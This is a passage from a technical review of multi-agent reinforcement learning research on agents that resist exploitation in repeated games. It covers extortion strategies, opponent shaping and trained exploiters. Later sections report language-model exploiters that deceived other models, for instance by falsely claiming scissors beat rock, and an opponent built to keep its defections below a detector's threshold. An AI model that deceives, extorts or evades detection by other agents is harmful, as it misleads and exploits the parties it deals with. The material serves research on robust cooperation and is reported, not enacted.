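Clifton and Riché built an opponent that tries to keep its defections below the agent's detection threshold. The opponent assumes a particular value for the threshold and simulates the agent's test on its own behaviour. If it predicts that the agent would detect a defection, it cooperates. Otherwise, it acts selfishly.

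The L-TFT agent played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays −1 each, mutual defection pays −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while the cooperator gets −3. The table gives average rewards per step over 4,000 steps, first for the L-TFT agent and then for its partner. The number beside each exploiter is the cutoff that the exploiter assumes.

| Partner | Agent with cutoff 0.55 | Agent with cutoff 0.75 | Agent with cutoff 0.95 |
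|---|---|---|---|
| L-TFT 0.55 | −1.28, −1.20 | −1.44, −0.97 | −1.21, −1.06 |
| L-TFT 0.75 | −0.97, −1.48 | −1.13, −1.10 | −1.12, −1.10 |
| L-TFT 0.95 | −0.98, −1.38 | −1.09, −1.13 | −1.11, −1.11 |
| Exploiter 0.55 | −1.03, −1.41 | −1.19, −1.11 | −1.20, −1.06 |
| Exploiter 0.75 | −1.06, −1.43 | −1.25, −1.11 | −1.27, −1.03 |
| Exploiter 0.95 | −0.91, −1.81 | −1.21, −1.35 | −1.41, −0.98 |

Against an agent with a cutoff of 0.95, the exploiter that had access to the cutoff earned −0.98, slightly more than it would have earned from full cooperation. The agent earned −1.41, compared with −1.11 against a copy of itself. When the same exploiter met an agent with a cutoff of 0.55, it earned only −1.81, because that agent punished defections that the agent with the higher cutoff would have left unpunished. But two agents with a cutoff of 0.55 did worse together than two with a cutoff of 0.95, presumably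 because they punished each other by mistake more often.

The exploiter's advantage is uncertain. It earned 0.13 more per step than a second L-TFT agent with the same cutoff earned in its place, and each average has a standard error of up to 0.1. The table's two entries for the match between cutoffs of 0.55 and 0.95 also show noise. They should be the same because the game is symmetric, but the agent with the higher cutoff earned −1.38 in one and −1.21 in the other. The L-TFT agent's loss of 0.30 per step is better supported.

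Neither designer can safely settle on one version in advance. In the equilibrium that Clifton and Riché calculated from the table, the first designer uses a cutoff of 0.95 with probability 0.88 and a cutoff of 0.55 otherwise. The second uses L-TFT with a cutoff of 0.55 with probability 0.88, and otherwise uses the exploiter that assumes a cutoff of 0.95. Their average rewards are −1.23 and −1.08. Given the noise, the exact probabilities mean little, but the calculation shows why a designer might want to keep the cutoff unpredictable.

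Clifton and Riché conclude that L-TFT avoids exploitation over longer horizons. They base this on the last ten episodes, in which the average reward was within 0.03 of −1 in every pairing. They suggest that the exploiter cooperated because it came to expect punishment for any defection. The decline in exploration probably contributed, since the exploiter's defections could no longer pass as random moves.

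"Avoids exploitation" is thus a claim about the agent's long-run average. In the first 4,000 steps, the agent earned about 1,200 points less against the exploiter than against a copy of itself, and it does not recover those points by cooperating later. If both players cooperated from then on, the loss would average 0.03 points a step over 40,000 steps and 0.003 over 400,000. Even in the first 4,000 steps, the agent did better than the −2 a step it could have secured by always defecting.

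The experiment does not bound how much a better exploiter could gain. The exploiter tested here checks only whether the agent would detect its next defection, and does not plan ahead. It also has to guess the cutoff, and a wrong guess can greatly reduce its rewards. An ordinary selfish learner, which does not simulate the test, earned low rewards against L-TFT, but the punishments left L-TFT with low rewards too.

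## Partners that learn, adapt or commit first

Even an agent with the right rewards and an accurate detector can't be sure its threats will work, because their effect depends on how the partner chooses its policy. Some partners have a fixed policy. Others know the agent's full rule and play a best response to it. Learners don't know the rule at first and adjust their policies according to the rewards they receive. Other partners commit to a demand before the game begins and count on the agent to give way.

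amTFT's theorem covers only the partner that best-responds with full knowledge. CCC's theorem covers only partners with a fixed policy. Neither theorem covers learners. A partner that has committed to a demand has a fixed policy by the time play begins, so amTFT's incentives come too late to influence it.

### An incentive that a learner may not find

Suppose an amTFT agent punishes each defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma for two rounds. A partner that is still choosing its moves at random spends half its time under punishment. It averages 1.5 in the rounds where it cooperates and 3 in the rounds where it defects. A learner that compares these averages will defect more often, and defection still has the higher average when the learner defects almost all the time. It then earns about 7/3 a round, although steady cooperation would earn it 3. To learn that steady cooperation earns more, it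 has to connect each defection with the punishment that follows and keep cooperating long enough for the punishments to stop.

Many learning algorithms aim for low external regret, a measure that does not account for this connection. External regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned over the whole game, with the partner's moves unchanged, and what the learner actually earned. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, replacing one cooperative move with a defection adds 2 points if the partner cooperated and 1 point if it defected. A learner's external regret is therefore at least as large as the number of times it has cooperated. If its regret per round tends to zero, so does its rate of cooperation, whatever strategy the partner uses. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that two tit-for-tat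 players do badly by this measure. With the payoffs used here, 1,000 rounds of mutual cooperation leave each of them with a regret of 2,000.

Experiments with selfish learners have had mixed results. Morri and colleagues paired a PPO learner with their switching agent, and the learner settled on cooperation. Clifton and Riché report in a 2020 working draft, *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, that a selfish learner and their learning tit-for-tat agent ended up defecting against each other.

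### Learning algorithms as strategies

When both agents learn, their designers need to know whether the learning algorithms themselves are best responses to each other. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, treat each designer's choice of algorithm as a move in a larger game. A pair of algorithms (π, ρ) is a learning equilibrium if neither designer gains by deploying a different one:

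$$U_1(M,\pi',\rho)\le U_1(M,\pi,\rho), \qquad U_2(M,\pi,\rho')\le U_2(M,\pi,\rho)$$

for all alternatives π′ and ρ′ and for every game M in a given class, where U is the long-run average payoff. The agents don't know at the start which of these games they are playing, so the same pair of algorithms has to satisfy the condition in all of them.

An efficient learning equilibrium must also work quickly. After a number of rounds polynomial in the required precision and the number of actions, each player must earn nearly as much as in some equilibrium of the one-round game, and deviating must no longer bring a noticeable gain. Brafman and Tennenholtz construct such an equilibrium for repeated games in which both players see all actions and payoffs. The players first try every combination of actions, which takes four rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and then play an equilibrium of the game they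 have discovered. Each punishes the other for departing from this plan.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium the players discover is mutual defection, so a learning equilibrium need not be cooperative. Brafman and Tennenholtz also prove that a version exists that maximises the players' combined payoff. But when players see each other's actions but not each other's payoffs, an efficient learning equilibrium does not always exist.

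Clifton and Riché extend the idea to games with states. They construct a cooperative learning equilibrium for agents that can each verify whether the other is following the agreed learning algorithm. The agents divide play into blocks, and if one departs from the algorithm in one block, the other punishes it in the next.

### Foolproof Cooperative Learning

Jacq and colleagues designed Foolproof Cooperative Learning (FCL) as a cooperative learning equilibrium for symmetric games, in which swapping the players' strategies swaps their payoffs. The players repeat a stage game, such as one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma or one trip across a small grid, and each tries to maximize its average payoff per stage.

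An FCL agent learns the pair of policies with the highest total reward. If these policies favour one player, the players swap roles from stage to stage, so both earn the same on average. In a symmetric game, this maximises both the total payoff and the worse-off player's payoff, so designers who prefer different measures can agree on it.

When a partner deviates, the agent retaliates with a minimax policy, meaning the policy that makes the partner's best possible payoff as low as it can be. Let V^c be the partner's average payoff per stage from cooperation, V^d its best payoff against a cooperator, and V^r its best payoff under retaliation. The retaliation lasts K stages, where

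$$K=\left\lceil \frac{V^d-V^c}{V^c-V^r}\right\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. The fraction divides the gain from a defection by the loss from one stage of retaliation. Because V^r already assumes the partner's best reply, the formula doesn't need amTFT's premise that a partner under punishment can do no better than defect. A partner that defects, sits through the retaliation and defects again has an average of

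$$\frac{V^d+K\,V^r}{K+1}\le V^c.$$

However, the two sides can be equal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, K is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so this partner earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. It averages 3, the same as it would by cooperating, while the agent's average falls from 3 to 0.5. A second round of retaliation would break the tie by reducing the partner's average to 7/3. Jacq and colleagues' own version of the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same tie, and they report that adding 1 to K made the agent significantly more robust to selfish learners.

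The published algorithm is stricter than the strategy in the proof because it also counts defections during retaliation. With K = 1, it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly like tit-for-tat, and the tie disappears. With the extra round, each defection adds two rounds of retaliation and each round played removes one. A partner that has defected 100 times in a row must then cooperate for 101 rounds, earning nothing, before the agent cooperates again. This strongly deters a partner that understands it, but a learner is unlikely to cooperate long enough to find the reward.

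Jacq and colleagues prove that FCL is a learning equilibrium for all repeated symmetric games with finitely many states and actions. This means that in each game, after some stage, no other algorithm would earn more on average against FCL than FCL itself does. The theorem doesn't limit how late that stage comes or how much an FCL agent loses before it.

The proof also requires all players to see each other's actions and rewards. The agents must keep exploring forever, though less and less often, so that they try every action in every state infinitely many times. FCL agents use a common random seed to generate a shared exploration schedule, and they do not count anything that happens at the scheduled times as defection. A partner that knows the schedule can defect at those times without punishment, but the scheduled times become too rare to affect its long-run average reward.

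The experiments did not meet the requirement of endless exploration. In the matrix games, the chance of exploring started at one half and fell by a tenth of its value at each stage, which gives about five exploratory stages in total. The total for the grid games is about 200.

Jacq and colleagues tested FCL against two selfish learners in three matrix games and four grid games, with 20 runs of each. Neither learner scored more against FCL than a second FCL agent did. In rock-paper-scissors, all agents averaged zero. In the other games, the selfish learners scored less than they would have by cooperating, so FCL removed the gain from defection but did not lead them to the best response. Two opponents are too few to show that no algorithm can do better against FCL, so only the proof supports that claim.

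### Refusing an unfair offer

DiGiovanni and Tewari designed LAFF for partners that may use quite different algorithms. Their main example is the game of Chicken, in which each player can yield or insist. Both get 0.5 if both yield and 0 if both insist. If only one insists, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0.25. An agent that just learns a best response will yield forever to a partner that always insists. They call this exploitation, although the agent still earns its security level of 0.25.

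Their standard of fairness is the egalitarian bargaining solution, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security levels. The players achieve this in Chicken by taking turns to insist, which gives each an average payoff of 0.625, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma by cooperating.

Formally, an algorithm is non-exploitable if no partner of a certain kind can average more than its fair share against it in the long run. Such a partner follows a fixed policy based on a limited number of recent rounds. It keeps the agent's best possible average clearly below a chosen fairness threshold, and it would earn more than its own fair share if the agent merely protected its security level.

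A partner that always insists in Chicken meets both conditions. No partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets the second, because an agent protecting its security level defects and leaves the partner with a payoff of at most 1. The definition therefore requires nothing of an algorithm in that game, although LAFF still punishes defectors there.

Against the constant insister, LAFF keeps taking turns as if the partner were doing the same. The partner gets 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so it averages 0.5, less than it would have earned from the fair arrangement. LAFF averages 0.125, half of what it would have earned by yielding.

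In games where deviating from the fair arrangement pays, the agent adds a punishment. It plays a minimax policy if the partner has deviated in any of the last K′ rounds, where

$$K'=\left\lceil \frac{r+\epsilon}{\mu_E-\mu_S}\right\rceil.$$

Here r is the largest possible gain from one deviation, μ_E is the partner's fair payoff and μ_S is its security level. The small margin ε prevents the tie that occurs in FCL's formula. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, K′ is 2, and a constant defector is punished for as long as it defects.

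LAFF has a different target for each of three classes of partner:

| Partner | LAFF's target |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy based on the last few rounds | The most that any policy could earn, provided this is not below the fairness threshold |
| Follower, which learns a best response once the agent's behaviour settles | The fair payoff if the partner insists on its own fair share, or the best enforceable deal if it accepts anything |
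| Adversarial partner, which may do anything | The security level |

The algorithm tries the most profitable possibilities first. It starts by learning a best response, and if the rewards are too low, it insists on the best deal for itself that it can enforce. It then proposes a fair division, and as a last resort it protects its security level.

DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, the agent's total shortfall from these targets over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, so its average shortfall per round tends to zero. The guarantee excludes adversarial partners that come close to their fair share while the agent protects its security level. LAFF might misclassify them as exploiters, and if it tolerated them, real exploiters could imitate them.

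In tests on 11 games of 200,000 rounds each, the shortfall usually levelled off, but in three games it kept growing in proportion to the length of the game. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that the algorithm's tests were hard to tune and may need longer games. In their tournament of eight algorithms, two LAFF agents earned 0.77 and 0.74 on average, and no other algorithm would have earned more against LAFF. LAFF is therefore in learning equilibrium with itself, at least when designers can choose only from these eight.

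### Partners that no learner can win over

LAFF's guarantees hold for certain classes of partner, not for every partner that is willing to cooperate. DiGiovanni and Tewari note that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, no algorithm can guarantee a best response to both a partner that cooperates unconditionally and one that plays grim trigger. The agent earns most by defecting against the first and cooperating with the second, but it can tell them apart only by defecting, and one defection against grim trigger ends cooperation for good.

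Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with all partners that are flexible and open-ended, even though such partners are relatively forgiving. Roughly, a partner is flexible if it will eventually cooperate with some fixed strategy, and open-ended if earlier play never permanently rules out that cooperation.

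A simplified argument for the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can happen. If a learner loses nothing in the long run to a constant defector, the share of rounds in which it cooperates with that defector must tend to zero, so after some round N the share always stays below one half. A different partner might defect for the first N rounds and then cooperate whenever the learner has cooperated throughout the second half of the game so far. From then on, the learner could always get this partner to cooperate by cooperating for as many rounds as the game has already lasted. But it never does, because the partner has so far behaved exactly like a constant defector. The learner therefore earns at most 1 a round in the long run, when it could have earned 3.

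So a designer cannot promise both negligible losses to defectors and cooperation with every partner that might be won over. Tit-for-tat, for example, stops cooperating with the partner in this argument after one round.

However, the argument doesn't contradict amTFT's theorem, because the partner is not playing a best response. It earns about 1 a round against tit-for-tat when it could have earned 3 by cooperating. The impossibility result also allows cooperation with copies and with particular kinds of learner. Loftin and Oliehoek propose assuming that partners adapt rationally, instead of requiring success with every adaptive partner.

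### Regret that counts the partner's reactions

Liu and colleagues instead change the measure of success. Their repeated policy regret compares what a player earned with what it could have earned from a different strategy if the partner had reacted to that strategy from the start. Write U_T for the player's expected total over T rounds, π for its actual strategy, σ for the partner's, and 𝒞 for the set of alternatives under consideration. The regret is then

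$$R_T=\max_{\pi'\in\mathcal{C}}U_T(\pi',\sigma)-U_T(\pi,\sigma).$$

Two tit-for-tat players have almost no regret of this kind. Either player's best alternative is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 points however long the game lasts.

No algorithm can keep this regret low against every partner. Liu and colleagues prove that low regret is possible only if the alternative strategies don't change too quickly over time and neither they nor the partner have perfect memory. In one of their examples, the partner's second move either copies or reverses the player's first move, and the partner then repeats that second move forever. The player can't know in advance which first move will lead to permanent cooperation. This partner needs to remember only the previous round, so a short memory is not enough to make low regret possible.

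They therefore assume that the influence of past moves fades. The first of their three algorithms limits the full regret but needs a solver for a kind of optimisation problem that may be computationally intractable. The second limits a simpler form of regret, in which the player considers changing its strategy at only one step at a time. With two players, the guarantee requires that a change in the recent history, including the last round, multiplies the probability of each action by a factor between 7/8 and 8/7. A defection can then reduce the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by at most 1/15. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the defector therefore loses at most 4/15 of a point in that round, and less in later ones, while the defection itself gains at least 1. So the guarantee covers only partners that react too weakly to make cooperation worthwhile.

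The third algorithm limits the full regret without such a solver and allows stronger reactions. It works with partners that have a limited memory, play every action with some probability and change their strategy slowly, such as a tit-for-tat player that makes occasional errors. But after each round the algorithm uses the partner's probabilities for every possible recent history, whereas an agent in an ordinary game sees only the partner's move.

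In Liu and colleagues' experiments with Stag Hunt, players who minimised the simpler form of regret reached the better outcome more often. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in Stag Hunt even in a single round, so the result is weak evidence about social dilemmas. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, study a related trade-off and work out which payoffs remain possible when two players meet different standards of regret.

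### Committing to an unequal split

A partner that never adapts can take advantage of an agent that adapts well. Press and Dyson found a class of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, called zero-determinant strategies, that use only the last round and force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) reports their conclusion that such a strategy will always dominate an opponent that adapts to maximise its own payoff. The class includes extortion strategies, which *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) defines as those that keep a player's surplus a fixed percentage above its opponent's.

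The table shows how likely one extortioner is to cooperate when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. In it, x and y are the payoffs of the extortioner and its partner in the previous round.

| Who cooperated in the last round | x, y | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move | (x − 1) − 3(y − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3, 3 | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner | 0, 5 | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
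| Only the partner | 5, 0 | 7/26 | 7/26 | 7 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column counts the extortioner's last move as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected. Over a long game, the expected changes cancel except for the first and last terms, so their average tends to zero. Since the last column is always 26 times the fourth, its average also tends to zero. If s_X and s_Y are the long-run averages of the extortioner and its partner, it follows that

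$$s_X-1=3\,(s_Y-1).$$

The partner cannot escape this relation by any strategy. It can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's gain three times as much, and its best response is to cooperate in every round. It then earns 1.91 and the extortioner earns 3.73. Other strategies hold the extortioner to less but also earn less for themselves:

| Agent facing the extortioner | Agent's average | Extortioner's average |
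|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| amTFT with two-round punishments | 1.43 | 2.30 |
| Tit-for-tat, or CCC with a slack of 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Another extortioner | 1 | 1 |

Two designers who must each choose between an extortioner and an agent that always cooperates are therefore playing a version of Chicken. Each earns 3 points a round if both choose the cooperator and 1 if both choose the extortioner. If only one chooses the extortioner, that designer earns 3.73 and the other earns 1.91. A designer who expects the other to choose the cooperator will choose the extortioner, but if both reason this way, each earns 1 instead of 3.

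DiGiovanni and Tewari's tournament included an algorithm called Bully, which commits to the most profitable deal it can enforce. It averaged 0.91 against a Q-learner, which averaged 0.63, and that pairing was a learning equilibrium. Two Bully agents playing each other earned only 0.48 and 0.44. Against LAFF, which resists such demands, Bully earned 0.61 and LAFF earned 0.49.

Extortion is less successful in evolving populations, where a strategy meets copies of itself more often as it spreads. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies* shows that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable unless they can recognise one another. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) finds that a generous subset of these strategies, which forgives defectors, does well in all but the smallest populations. These results give little protection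 to a single agent whose partner has already committed to a strategy.

A conditional cooperator can deter extortion only if the other designer knows about it before choosing an agent. A designer who expects to meet the amTFT agent in the table earns more with a cooperative agent (3 a round) than with the extortioner (2.30). If that designer has already deployed the extortioner, amTFT's punishments reduce amTFT's own payoff from 1.91 to 1.43 without changing the extortioner's strategy.

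## Training an opponent to find the weakness

Tournament scores depend on which agents take part. The defector in Lerer and Peysakhovich's Safety score trained against another selfish learner, never against the agent it tests. A more demanding test stops the agent from learning and trains a new opponent, called an exploiter, to earn as much as possible against it.

Write π for the agent's policy, ρ for its partner's and π^C for the cooperative policy. The most that any partner could gain by doing something other than cooperate is

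$$E(\pi)=\max_{\rho}V^2(\pi,\rho)-V^2(\pi,\pi^C).$$

If cooperation is the partner's best choice, E(π) is zero. Training produces one exploiter, and its gain is a lower limit on E(π). A gain clearly larger than the noise in the scores therefore refutes the claim that cooperation is the partner's best choice. If the exploiter gains nothing, that shows only that this training run found no weakness.

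Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, shows how much depends on what the exploiter can learn. A partner that defects at random with probability x averages 3 + 2x − 3x² − x³ against it, which is highest when x is about 0.29. A partner that remembers its own last move can do better by alternating:

| Partner of tit-for-two-tats | Partner's long-run average | Gain over cooperation |
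|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | −2 |
| Defects at random at the best rate | 3.30 | 0.30 |
| Alternates between defection and cooperation | 4 | 1 |

A designer who relied on an exploiter with no memory would find the weakness but underestimate it by more than two thirds.

An exploiter can also fail because it learns badly. A learner that starts with random moves against grim trigger soon sets off permanent defection, and from then on defection is its best move. It ends up earning about 1 a round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation, and never tries any subtler way of cheating. A failed exploiter is better evidence that an agent resists exploitation if the exploiter at least reached the cooperative payoff.

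### A fresh learner against amTFT

Lerer and Peysakhovich ran such a test in Coins by fixing the policy of one player, the teacher, and training a selfish learner from scratch against it. When the teacher cooperated unconditionally, the learner took coins of both colours. It did the same against a trained defector, but learned much more slowly because the defector reached the coins so quickly that a beginner had little chance to collect any. Against amTFT, the learner learned to cooperate, and both players earned more than two selfish players would have.

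This is better evidence for the third promise than amTFT's incentive score, which compares only two fixed policies for the partner. But the learner may have been unable to find the most obvious weakness. If it had the same kind of network as the other Coins agents, it saw only the current board, so it could not have counted its own thefts and stopped just before the total debit reached amTFT's threshold.

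They also tried the test in the Pong Player's Dilemma but could not complete it. The threat of competitive play deters only a learner that gives enough weight to distant rewards, and their training algorithm, A3C, was unstable at the settings this required. A successful training run could have shown whether a partner profits from defecting in Pong. Their two sets of Pong results leave this unclear, because amTFT's incentive score is 2.5 in one and 0 in the other.

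### Learned reciprocity

In amTFT and CCC, the designer writes the rule that switches between cooperation and defection. Other agents learn to reciprocate during training, and no theorem identifies a partner's best response to them.

Eccles and colleagues trained "imitators", which receive extra reward for matching how nicely their partners behave, alongside a selfish learner. In Coins, these pairs did better than two selfish learners but cooperated less than amTFT and its learner, which cooperated almost perfectly. Eccles and colleagues think this is because amTFT responds to defection more clearly. In Cleanup, a five-player game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river, a selfish learner surrounded by imitators learned to help with the cleaning. When copies of this learner continued training only with one another, they soon stopped contributing. These experiments measure how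 well imitators teach a partner while both are learning, so they do not test a frozen agent.

A larger body of work goes under the name of opponent shaping, which *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) describes as acting to manipulate how the other player learns. The best-known early method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. An ordinary "naive" learner adjusts its policy parameters θ₁ to raise V¹(θ₁, θ₂), as if the other player's parameters θ₂ were fixed. LOLA adjusts θ₁ to raise

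$$V^1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2),\qquad \Delta\theta_2=\alpha\,\frac{\partial V^2(\theta_1,\theta_2)}{\partial\theta_2}.$$

Here Δθ₂ is the next learning step a naive partner would take, and α sets its size. The step depends on θ₁, so the agent can influence it by changing its own policy.

For example, suppose that the partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates at random half the time. The agent cooperates with probability (1 + r)/2 after the partner cooperates and (1 − r)/2 after it defects, so r measures how strongly the agent reciprocates. As long as the partner keeps cooperating half the time, the agent averages 2.25 whatever r is, and a naive learner has no reason to change it. But if the partner becomes slightly more cooperative, its own average changes at a rate of

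$$3.5\,r-1.5$$

per unit of extra cooperation. The partner's next learning step is therefore towards defection if r is below 3/7 and towards cooperation if r is above it. The agent earns more from a more cooperative partner, so LOLA raises r. Two LOLA agents can learn tit-for-tat in this way, although two naive learners usually end up defecting.

In this literature, "hard to exploit" sometimes describes a learning rule and sometimes a finished policy. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA's learning rule against an agent that anticipated a LOLA step instead of a naive one. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports that this agent did no better against LOLA than a second LOLA agent did, which suggested that LOLA was hard to exploit. Later work tests whether cooperation is the best response to the finished policy, and an agent can pass either test while failing the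 other.

### Exploiting an agent while it learns

Lu and colleagues exploited LOLA with their method, M-FOS, which treats a series of games as one larger game. After each game, the partner updates its policy by its usual learning rule, and M-FOS chooses a new policy. M-FOS learns to maximise its total reward over the series, so it can give up reward early to make the partner easier to exploit later. It doesn't need access to the partner's learning rule.

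They used the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as Clifton and Riché, with −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. The averages cover 100 policy updates:

| Target | Target's average with a copy | Target's average against M-FOS | M-FOS's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98 | −2.14 | −0.51 |
| LOLA | −1.09 | −2.09 | −0.73 |

Both targets scored below the −2 they would have secured by always defecting. Against the naive learner, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then kept switching between an extortion-like policy and outright defection. The learner could not adapt quickly enough to either. Two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01, close to full cooperation, after training that gradually replaced naive partners with copies of the agent.

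The figures in the table come from two versions of M-FOS, one trained with PPO and the other with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful of many random variations. The PPO version failed against LOLA, averaging −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02. If Lu and colleagues had tried only that version, LOLA would have seemed safe. But the genetic algorithm version did worse than the PPO version against the naive learner, earning −0.75 rather than −0.51.

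In Coins, a naive PPO learner scored 4.25 with a copy and −24.62 against M-FOS, which scored 44.26. Two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each.

Whether LOLA cooperates with copies of itself also depends on the game. In a version of Chicken in which each player loses 100 points in a collision, two LOLA agents averaged about −86. Each drove straight ahead to try to make the other yield.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, confirmed that learning-aware agents extort naive learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even when they start out as pure defectors. When two agents that had learned to extort then trained against each other, both became cooperative. But agents that trained only with other learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Robust cooperation emerged when the training population included both naive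 and learning-aware agents. Extorting a naive learner earns more reward than mutual defection, which draws agents away from defecting. Other learning-aware agents resist extortion, which pushes the agents towards cooperation.

Meulemans and colleagues found a similar pattern in a two-player version of Cleanup in which players can temporarily freeze each other. The naive partner did more of the cleaning and froze the other player less often. Even so, it earned more than naive partners of agents trained with earlier shaping methods, because a cleaner river let both players collect more apples.

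### A safer score and a worse weakness

The clearest evidence against relying on a fixed defector comes from Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*. They compared their own agent, BRS, with POLA, a successor to LOLA that Zhao and colleagues designed for neural networks. The game was Coins on a three-by-three board, with 50 steps per game:

| Agent | Return against a constant defector | Return with a copy | What the exploiter did |
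|---|---|---|---|
| POLA | −0.03 | 0.23 | Defected at times and gained by it |
| BRS | −0.11 | 0.33 | Cooperated |

For comparison, an unconditional cooperator gets −0.31 against the defector and 0.34 with a copy. (Returns in Coins are not comparable from one paper to the next. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), for instance, keeps two coins on a board whose edges wrap around and averages rewards over 15 steps.)

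The exploiter, which used Monte Carlo tree search, earned more against POLA than it would have earned by cooperating. It gained no such advantage against BRS, although POLA is the safer agent by the first column. Before each move, the exploiter simulated many continuations of the game against the agent's actual policy and chose the move that led to the best results. POLA had learned to anticipate only a few of its opponent's learning steps, so its training did not prepare it for an opponent that optimised for longer.

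BRS trains an agent against an approximate best responder called the detective. For each of its possible actions, the detective simulates a few steps of the agent playing against a random player and uses the results to predict how the agent will react. Training adjusts the agent's policy based on how it directly affects the agent's own moves and how it affects the detective's. A policy that punishes theft earns more because the detective steals less from it.

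Aghajohari and colleagues also had to train the agent against itself. Otherwise, it learned policies that resembled extortion and did not cooperate with copies of itself. An agent trained only with best responders can rely on its opponent to yield, which a copy doesn't do.

*Best Response Shaping* concludes that full cooperation is the best response to BRS. The search supports a weaker claim, because it only approximates a best response and was run against agents from just three BRS training runs. But the same search did find a weakness in POLA, so its failure to find one in BRS is more informative than if it had never exploited any agent.

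### Cooperation on bad terms

A learner can come to cooperate with a frozen agent that is not a good conditional cooperator. Meulemans and colleagues trained LOLA agents to look 20 learning steps ahead, froze one of their policies and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner came to cooperate, but on terms that favoured the LOLA agent.

This agent would pass a test that checked only whether the learner found a profitable way to defect. But two such agents earned little when they played each other, because each tried to extort the other. LOLA agents that looked only a few steps ahead did cooperate with each other. Meulemans and colleagues explain that a short look-ahead keeps the imagined partner close to the actual LOLA agent, which resists extortion. After many steps, the imagined partner has become a naive learner, which the agent can profitably extort.

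### Language models as targets and exploiters

Language models can be exploited even though they start with knowledge of human norms. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted M-FOS to language models. Two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other and trained with PPO. One was an ordinary learner that updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after every five games and had a running count of past outcomes in its prompt.

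Two ordinary learners playing each other ended up earning 1 point a round each, the payoff from mutual defection. Against the shaper, the ordinary learner earned 0.10 and the shaper earned 3.96, close to the maximum. The learner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper did about as well against learners that initially cooperated 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not have the same effect, so the shaper's extra information alone cannot explain the result.

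Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's reward so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. The pair then cooperated, and the ordinary learner earned 2.86. The same technique can lead a partner to cooperate or to be exploited, depending on the shaper's reward. It works only on a partner that is still learning, so a designer can prevent it by freezing the agent before deployment, but an exploiter can then train against a fixed target.

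*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* tests frozen models in this way. Its main game is Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the coins are split in proportion to their requests. They earn the most together if they reveal their hands honestly and the player with the winning hand takes all the coins.

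The exploiter was Qwen 2.5 7B, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its own reward. Its first target was the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, a 2025 model running at low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the exploiter began to earn more than the target, and its reward kept rising while the target's fell. One of its tactics was to claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. Another exploiter succeeded against GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, though this result comes from a single training run.

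The remedy that the paper tests is Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that Duque and colleagues developed for smaller networks. LOLA is impractical for large models because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. Two later methods, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, work through the opponent's Q-values instead of simulating its learning steps. Advantage Alignment assumes that the opponent is more likely to choose actions with higher Q-values. It then changes how much credit the agent's action at step t receives during training:

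$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k.$$

The advantage, A, measures how much better an action turned out for a player than expected. A¹ is the agent's advantage and A² its partner's, γ is a discount factor, and β sets the strength of the added term. Actions that help the partner gain credit if the agent has recently done better than expected and lose credit if it has done worse. For example, with β at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, an action with an advantage of 1 for the partner loses 0.9 points of credit when the weighted sum of the agent's past advantages is −2. Training requires both players' rewards, but the trained agent can act without them.

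In Trust-and-Split, the average scores per round were:

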